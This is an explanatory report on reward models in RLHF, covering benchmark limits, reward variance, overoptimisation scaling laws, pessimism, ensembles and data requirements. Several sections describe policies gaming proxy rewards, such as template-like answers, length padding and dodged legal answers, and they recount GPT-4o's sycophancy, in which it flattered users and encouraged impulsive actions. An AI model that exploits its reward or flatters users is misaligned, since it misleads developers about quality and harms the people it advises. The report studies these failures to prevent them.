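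With reinforcement learning, however, reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 did not always produce better policies. The team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, a policy that had learned only from example answers and averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies. But among reward models built and trained similarly to the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality. Those policies roughly matched a version of Tulu 3 trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3.

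Some reward models with higher benchmark scores gave much worse results in reinforcement learning. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though that model and Tulu 3 share the same pretrained Llama base. They also dropped when the reward model was trained only on Skywork pairs but the policy was trained on Tulu prompts. Other benchmarks similarly predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

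Best-of-N results are easier to predict because the policy stays fixed and the reward model only chooses among familiar kinds of responses. In reinforcement learning, the responses change with every update. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, rather than simply download the model.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* similarly found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy on Arena Hard. A reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make responses longer, while training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

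### Why an accurate reward model can be slow to train with

Benchmark accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the responses that a policy normally produces receive almost the same score, the scores provide little signal for making any of them more probable.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this using the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. With other factors held fixed, the time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

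(average variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose B is the best of three responses, A is second and C is the worst. The policy produces A and B each about half the time and almost never produces C.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for B | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Score for A | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Score for C | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Variance over the policy's responses | 0.000025 | 0.25 |

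The first reward model ranks every pair correctly but barely distinguishes A from B. The second wrongly ranks C above A, but it clearly separates A from B, the two responses the policy usually writes. The second model's variance is 10,000 times as large as the first's, so the theoretical minimum training time is about 22 times as long with the first. Scaling up the first model's scores would not solve this if the developer then adjusts both models to the same overall range, because most of the first model's range comes from its score for C, which the policy hardly ever writes.

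Variance also depends on the policy. If another policy often wrote C, the first reward model's scores for that policy's responses would vary widely. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, and no single benchmark score can reflect this. Razin and colleagues proved the comparisons between reward models for a simplified policy that stores a separate value for every possible response. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the gold reward itself.

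An accurate reward model with low variance trains the policy slowly, which may only require more computation. An inaccurate one with high variance is more harmful because it can quickly push the policy towards bad responses. Developers therefore need to measure both accuracy and variance.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking errors can speed up training. In their example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, accurate rewards first push it towards the mediocre response, where it can stall for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 sends the policy straight to the best one. An error may also be harmless if the wrongly scored response still scores below the policy's average reward, because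 training doesn't usually make such responses more common.

The team built this into a measure called harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if all the worse responses score below the average reward for the policy's own responses. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the improvement from reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with that improvement, and some correlations were negative. The tests used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward, and the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

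### Two judges with the same scores

Lai and colleagues found a case where two reward models with similar scores led to opposite results. The models were Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and both write out their reasoning. Each supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
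| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Accuracy on PPE Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Correct verdicts with a poor reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with a poor reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with a poor reason, PPE Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Quality of the trained policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. Only separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following showed that one policy was getting worse.

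The team's explanation is that RRM-32B more often chose the right response for the wrong reason. In one example from the paper, a user describes freezing during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and the other is clinical. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because that response uses a bulleted list. The judge's choice counts as correct, but a policy trained against this judge could learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

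A reward model that can't separate correctness from length has the same problem, but here the judge's written assessment gives a clue about which quality it is using. The clue is imperfect because the stated reason may not be what determined the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. The team checked these decisions against human annotators, but the measure may still favour judges that reason like Gemini. With only two judges compared, other differences between them could also have contributed to the collapse.

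Training a model on labels alone can improve its accuracy while making the reasons for its verdicts worse. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with a poor reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. A version rewarded only when both the verdict and the reason were right reached 76.3% accuracy, cut that share to 29.2%, and trained better policies. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on labels alone showed no rise in poorly reasoned correct verdicts on HelpSteer3.

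### What benchmarks are still useful for

Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad reward models. Testing a reward model on a few thousand pairs takes far less computation than training a policy against it, and in Malik and colleagues' experiments the lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies. The researchers describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning.

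Harder tests also make differences between models easier to see. Two Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on 77K preference pairs and the other on 26 million, differ by 3.3 points on RewardBench but 12.3 on RewardBench 2. One reason is that RewardBench 2 requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model with a 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one, independently, would rank it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Guessing also scores lower in this format, which leaves more room between a weak model and a strong one.

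A high score on a harder benchmark can still hide a weakness. QRM scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2, among the best results at the time, but only 52.3 on PPE Preference, barely better than guessing. Testing on several benchmarks gives some protection, as does choosing one close to the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are much more closely related to both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores are.

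Scores on newer benchmarks are also nearing the maximum. *Patterning in Practice* lists an average of 96.0 on RM-Bench for the experimental Skywork model, with 93.5 on the hard split.

RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement. The experimental Skywork model scores 86.5, and the standard version scores 84.1. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed 84.1 as the highest score among the existing systems it compared. Most of the remaining errors are in following precise instructions, mathematics and questions with several right answers, while the best scores on safety and focus are already above 97%.

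Some papers report scores above 90 on RewardBench 2, but they may have used an easier format. Lai and colleagues split each prompt into pairs, and GPT-5 scored 93.4 in that format. RRM-32B scored 88.5 in pairs, compared with 70.1 in *Skill-RM*'s results. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the choice of one response from four, but it leaves out the Ties category and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others to develop its method. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same format and prompts.

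## How do gaps in the data show up when a model is optimised?

A rare error in a reward model can go unnoticed in testing and still dominate a policy's responses after optimisation, as with the invented citations described earlier. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these above everything else but ranks all other responses perfectly. Only 3.9% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response, so the reward model is still about 96% accurate.

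With best-of-N, the system returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the N samples is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. To see the effect on quality, suppose that the true quality of ordinary responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a flawed response has a quality of −3.

| Samples (N) | Chance of returning a flawed response | Average true quality |
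|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.45 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.53 |
| 256 | 99.4% | −2.97 |

When the response with the highest proxy score is chosen from several samples, quality improves up to about six samples and then falls. With 64 samples, the chosen response is much worse than a single random one. The proxy score keeps rising because an extra sample cannot lower the highest score, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

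### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

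If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how soon it turns down.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at a KL of 4, or about 150 samples, and the gain disappears at a KL of 16, or about 24 million samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

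Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Random error in the scores cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but the gold reward still rises by a fixed share of the proxy's gain:

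(variance of gold reward) / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gold reward would level off or fall only if the errors were larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring responses, as with the invented citations.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same rise and fall in performance with DPO in 2024. Models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts under seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. When the constraint was loose, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse as it trained on the rest. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic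 in d fitted them about as well.

Correcting for length changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but the models still deteriorated when they moved too far from the reference model. The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward also had little or no relationship with the quality of the summaries, so a developer could not have used pairwise accuracy to decide when to stop training.

### Rubrics and legal answers

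The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. In rubric-based training, a language model checks each response against a list of criteria for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use at every step.

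The two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score, which served as the gold reward, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell only about 3 points in this medical experiment, but it fell from 67.5% to about 46% in a parallel experiment on science questions. Late in both experiments, the policy met about 95% or more of the weighted criteria on its training prompts.

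A judge that scored every response too high by the same amount would raise the proxy score but would not make the gold score fall. The gold judge's errors could still have changed as the policy's style changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the responses, which had become more uniform and template-like. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a policy can learn to meet them by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, regardless of what the answer contains.

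Their remedy was to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion earned a reward every time. All responses to the same prompt were scored on the same criteria, which kept their scores comparable. On science questions, leaving out half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions the gain was 2 points. The method slowed the deterioration but could not add criteria that were missing from the start, and the science score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were used.

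In a more extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-built reward based only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. This resembles what a reward model might learn from preference data if the good legal answers in its training pairs always had these features. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

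Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% after training, mostly because the policy stopped giving an answer. The share of responses containing a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and the answer was supposed to come last, so the policy often ran out of space as it wrote longer responses to earn more reward. It may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

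The average true reward showed little of this collapse because a correct answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. On the test questions, the average would have been about +0.10 before training and +0.03 after it. A policy that guesses and a policy that never answers both average about zero, so a developer needs to track the share of questions answered as well as the average reward.

### What was missing from GPT-4o's feedback

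In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes this and other changes, including ones involving memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

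A modest change in the weighting of rewards can change which response scores higher. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 2 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning will make flattering answers more common wherever this happens.

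A shortage of feedback probably didn't cause GPT‑4o's sycophancy. OpenAI gives no figure for the number of ratings, but its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The problem was more likely what the ratings measured. A thumbs-up records that a user liked one answer at that moment. The user usually has no franker answer to compare it with, and may not find out until later that the advice was bad. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. More thumbs-up ratings would have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely without adding any information about their long-term satisfaction.

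The tests before release had a similar gap. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

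OpenAI's account is limited evidence about any one reward signal. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. It published no experiment that removed only the user ratings. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

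### Why more comparisons may not help

The theory of coverage explains how a very large dataset can still lack what the optimiser needs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. One of its proofs uses four responses that differ in two features, A and B, which affect the outcome. For illustration, feature A could be an invented citation and feature B a short summary.

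| Response | Invented citation (−1) | Summary (+0.1) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Suppose all but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the remaining one is between 2 and 3. The many comparisons of 1 and 2 measure the value of a summary very precisely, but only the comparison of 2 and 3 gives any information about invented citations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator has about a 27% chance of preferring response 2 in that comparison, despite its invented citation.

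When that happens, maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting the scores, gives invented citations a large positive value. Nothing else in the data contradicts this value, and it stays finite only because the theory limits the size of the weights. The policy then picks response 1, which is a full point worse than response 4. Adding a million more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not change the 27% chance of this mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss in this example is at least 0.1 however large the dataset is.

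A pessimistic method avoids the mistake by scoring each response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. One comparison leaves a wide range of possible values for invented citations, including very negative ones, so responses 1 and 2 get low scores. The value of a summary is almost certain, so response 4 keeps its small lead over response 3. The method chooses response 4 even though no annotator judged it, because the comparisons of 1 and 2 measured the one feature that distinguishes it from response 3. The data therefore needs to cover the relevant differences between responses, but it need not include the exact responses.

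With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by no more than a constant times

√((p + log(1/δ))/n) × (a coverage factor),

where p is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. The coverage factor is large when the data contains little information about how the best policy's responses compare with a chosen reference point. Pessimism needs good coverage only of the best policy. Maximum likelihood is at risk from any poorly covered response whose score happens to come out too high.

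Pessimism also has a drawback, because the method would usually avoid a rare but valuable feature, just as it avoids invented citations, until annotators had compared that feature more often.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, extended the analysis to best-of-N. They measure the reward model's error, ε², as its average squared error over the initial policy's responses, and bound the shortfall from a better target policy by roughly

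C/N + √(N·ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. C measures how rare the target policy's responses are under the initial policy. More samples make it likelier that a good response is among them, so C/N shrinks. But best-of-N can also make any response up to N times as common, including those with the largest errors, so the average squared error over the chosen responses can be up to N times as large. If ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term grows from 0.2 with 16 samples to 0.8 with 256.

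At the best value of N, this bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth would therefore cut the best-of-N bound to a quarter and the best possible method's shortfall to an eighth. Best-of-N can also achieve a shortfall proportional to ε if none of the target policy's responses is much rarer under the initial policy than under the target policy. Even then, the developer has to choose N well, and the right value may differ from prompt to prompt.

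### KL penalties and pessimism

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the opening example, a policy that produced only responses with invented citations would have a KL divergence of log 50, or about 3.9, from the initial policy. Best-of-256 has a larger divergence, so a limit loose enough to allow it would also allow this failure.

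The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given KL, it allowed a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in the gold reward, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that staying near the initial policy gives less protection when the comparisons came from other models, because the reward model may be unreliable even near that policy. Zhu and colleagues are more favourable. They see regularisation towards the initial policy as a reasonable substitute for exact pessimism, which is impractical for neural networks.

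Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead. With this penalty, a response's probability grows only linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as it does with a KL penalty. Suppose ordinary responses score 0, and the 2% that contain an invented citation score 3. The table shows how common the flawed responses become as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty strength (β) | Flawed responses, KL penalty | Flawed responses, chi-squared penalty |
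|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 29% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 14% |

The same β does not give both penalties the same strength, so the useful comparison is down each column. The share of flawed responses rises far faster under the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty would also hold back an excellent response that was just as rare and scored the same, because it does not distinguish mistaken high scores from correct ones.

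Huang and colleagues implemented the method without retraining the policy. The method samples many responses, computes a threshold score, and accepts responses with a probability that rises linearly with their score above the threshold. Unlike best-of-N, it has a guarantee that does not weaken as the number of samples grows.

They tested the pessimistic method with Phi-3-Mini as the policy and up to 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model on that task, best-of-N gained slightly more than the pessimistic method, 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. They also chose the best penalty strength for the pessimistic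 method but did not tune the number of samples for best-of-N, so the results mainly show protection against sampling too much.

### Ensembles

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the five scores, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

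mean score − λ × (variance of the scores),

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. As in the work by Gao's team, a larger reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. To imitate human disagreement, the researchers also ran tests with 25% of the labels flipped.

With best-of-N, neither cautious method overoptimised, even with 12,500 samples. Averaging the five scores without a penalty still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, because one very high score can raise the average. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced the problem but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to remove it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. A developer with an ensemble can therefore use a much weaker KL penalty and keep more of the improvement.

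Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles using human preference data. Ensembles did better than single reward models, but even when their members had different pretraining seeds, the members shared errors that policies could exploit. Policies trained for good summaries wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

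The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the model that supplied the labels also scored the final policies, so apart from randomly flipped labels, the training data could not contain a mistake that this model would later penalise. The remaining errors came mostly from limited data and small reward models, and these errors tend to vary between ensemble members. Human labels can also reflect consistent habits, such as a preference for longer answers, which every member learns.

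Suppose each of five reward models has a 50% chance of overrating invented citations. If the errors are independent, all five will overrate them only about 3% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one model won't, so the lowest score will reveal the problem. If the error comes from the labels, all five will share it, and neither using the lowest score nor adding more models will help.

### Fresh labels from the current policy

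New comparisons can correct a shared error if they include responses that the optimised policy now generates. The choice of pairs matters because only those with exactly one flawed response provide information about the flaw.

| Responses in the pair | Pairs with exactly one flawed response |
|---|---|
| Two from the initial policy | 4% |
| Two from best-of-16 | 40% |
| Two from best-of-256 | 1% |
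| One from best-of-256, one from the initial policy | 97% |

Moderate optimisation makes informative pairs, in which only one response has the flaw, ten times as common. After strong optimisation, almost every response has the flaw, so comparing two of them no longer provides a useful contrast. A developer can avoid this by collecting labels before the flaw becomes this common, or by comparing the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version. More generally, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new pairs that differ in ways the existing data covers poorly.

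Fresh labels cannot help with good responses that the policy has stopped producing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a policy can lose good responses in this way even when the reward is exactly right. They measure coverage by how many samples the policy needs, on average, to produce one of the best responses. In their example, the initial policy needs at most six. As training proceeds, the average reward rises steadily, but the best response becomes so rare that the policy would need an exponentially large number of samples to produce it again. Training then stalls for a very long time.

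A KL penalty tied to the initial policy does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak to allow much improvement. Huang and colleagues show that regularly resetting the reference to the latest policy prevents it. Each stage can then have a strong penalty, and the policy can still move a long way over many stages. With a learned reward, however, the policy could also move further and further from the responses that annotators have judged, so resets would be safest when each one comes with new comparisons.

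New labels also depend on who gives them. If OpenAI had gathered more thumbs-up ratings on the updated GPT-4o, those ratings might well have favoured the flattering answers again, since the users who tested the model seemed to like it. Correcting the problem required someone who would mark those answers down, such as an expert tester or a user looking back on the advice weeks later.

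## How much data does a given amount of optimisation need?

The fewer comparisons a reward model is trained on, the sooner a policy can exploit its errors. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many comparisons best-of-16 or a long course of reinforcement learning requires. Early experiments measured the benefit of more data but found no clear formula for it. Work published in 2026 proposes one that includes both the number of comparisons and the amount of optimisation.

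### Early measurements

In their 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them barely raised the gold reward. Above that threshold, all the models improved with more data, and the larger ones usually improved faster.

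The models trained on small datasets needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. When the team made four passes through the same comparisons instead of one, the gold reward did not change. One pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much better result.

The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to the models of that time. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not cross the threshold much sooner, and noted that some other internal OpenAI results disagreed. Newer base models seem to need less data. *GFRIEND* (2025) used about 3,000 examples from Skywork's 80,000-pair set and, on some benchmarks, matched or beat public reward models trained on full datasets.

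Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared enlarging a dataset by adding questions with enlarging it by adding solutions to each question. They trained some reward models on 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions, and others on 40 solutions per question for between an eighth of those questions and all of them. Some of these datasets are equal in size. For example, 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions make 55,000 examples, as do 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions. Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to new questions. More data helped either way, but at equal dataset size the reward models trained on more questions consistently did better, especially with 64 answers to choose from.

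Adding prompts for training the policy was less useful. Hou and colleagues used over 200,000 prompts in reinforcement learning. The reward kept rising, but scores in mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then barely moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that results even fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% and 50%. Such prompts have no preference labels, so they give the policy more practice against the same reward model without correcting that model's errors.

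### A limit set by both data and optimisation

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias derive the combined formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. It uses three quantities:

- M is the number of comparisons.
- K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence allowed between the optimised policy and the initial one.
- p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

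The theory treats writing a response as picking one from a very long list. Each response on the list has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the list relevant, and the policy has to pick from that share. The initial policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns the average. The optimised policy can use the comparisons, and its gain is the amount by which its expected gold reward exceeds that average. Aouad and colleagues prove that

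gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof finds one limit from the KL budget and another from the data.

For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality. The average of any quantity f under the optimised policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the initial policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the average, where t is any positive number. Because the rewards are normally distributed, the average of e^f under the initial policy is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then becomes

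t·gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This inequality holds for every t, and its right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to where it started therefore cannot concentrate on the rare best responses, however much information it was trained on.

To find the limit set by the data, suppose that the KL budget is unlimited. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of those is just the average. At best, the labels give the exact reward of every response in the data, and the policy picks the best relevant one. On average, at most 2pM of the responses in the data are relevant.

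Let Z be the amount by which the best of these exceeds the average, or zero if none does. The average of e^(tZ) is no more than the total over all the candidates, which is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as the inequality for the KL budget, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits. The result holds for any method of training the reward model and for perfect or noisy labels, because the proof already allows the policy to depend on the exact rewards.

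### Setting the KL budget

A larger K raises the possible gain only until the amount of data becomes the tighter limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM), since slower growth leaves some of the data's value unused and faster growth risks overoptimising against the proxy. The table shows the resulting K for p = 0.001 and the equivalent number of samples in best-of-N.

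| Comparisons (M) | Limit on the gain from the data | KL budget, log(pM) | Equivalent best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5σ | 2.3 | About 26 |
| 100,000 | 3.3σ | 4.6 | About 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9σ | 6.9 | About 2,700 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.2 | About 27,000 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the labelling cost by 100 but raises the limit by a little over half. The number of samples, however, grows in proportion to M. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, and setting this equal to log(pM) gives N ≈ 2.7pM. With the same p, best-of-16 needs about 6,300 comparisons, best-of-256 about 95,000 and best-of-8,192 about 3 million.

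These numbers are only illustrations, because the value of p is an assumption. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, but do not estimate it. An error in p has the same effect as an equal proportional error in M. If p were 0.0001, log(pM) would be zero for 10,000 comparisons, and the rule would allow no optimisation.

The advice also concerns how fast K should grow, not its exact value. Raising K by 1 multiplies N by about 2.7. In the table's first row, a KL budget of 2.3 limits the gain to 2.1σ, below the 2.5σ that the data would allow, so a slightly larger budget might still increase the gain.

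Aouad and colleagues construct a favourable dataset to show that a policy can come near the limit. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, so 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 responses. As M grows with p fixed, the gain from this dataset comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. But the guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, so on average at least four of the ranked responses must be relevant to a prompt. With p = 0.001, that takes at least 8 million comparisons. The limits may therefore be out of reach for the smaller datasets in the table.

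The construction also uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, because a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. The formula therefore indicates where the gains should stop, but it does not predict the decline in gold reward that real experiments show, which must come from errors that an ideal proxy would not make.

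Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N allows for such errors and leads to more cautious advice. In their bound, the best N is proportional to ε^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. If ε² is inversely proportional to M, as in standard theory for simple models, N should grow only as the cube root of M. Ten times as many comparisons would then support about 2.2 times as many samples, instead of ten times as many. The increase is smaller because the bound covers the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated in rare responses that the reward model scores too highly.

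Additional data helps more when the amount of optimisation stays fixed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty. If the data cover the best policy under that penalty well enough, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of it grows only as 1/ε, so doubling the comparisons halves the shortfall. This is consistent with the slow growth in the table, because the table's target rises as the developer optimises harder.

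### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a small Qwen3 model and divided these into 300 pairs per prompt. The gold model labelled every pair. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons.

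To test the proxies, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest average gold reward and recorded the gain there. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives each sampled response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. This imitates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For the two smaller proxies, they repeated everything with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the originals.

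The team fitted four curves to the peak gains, each with a free starting level and slope. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

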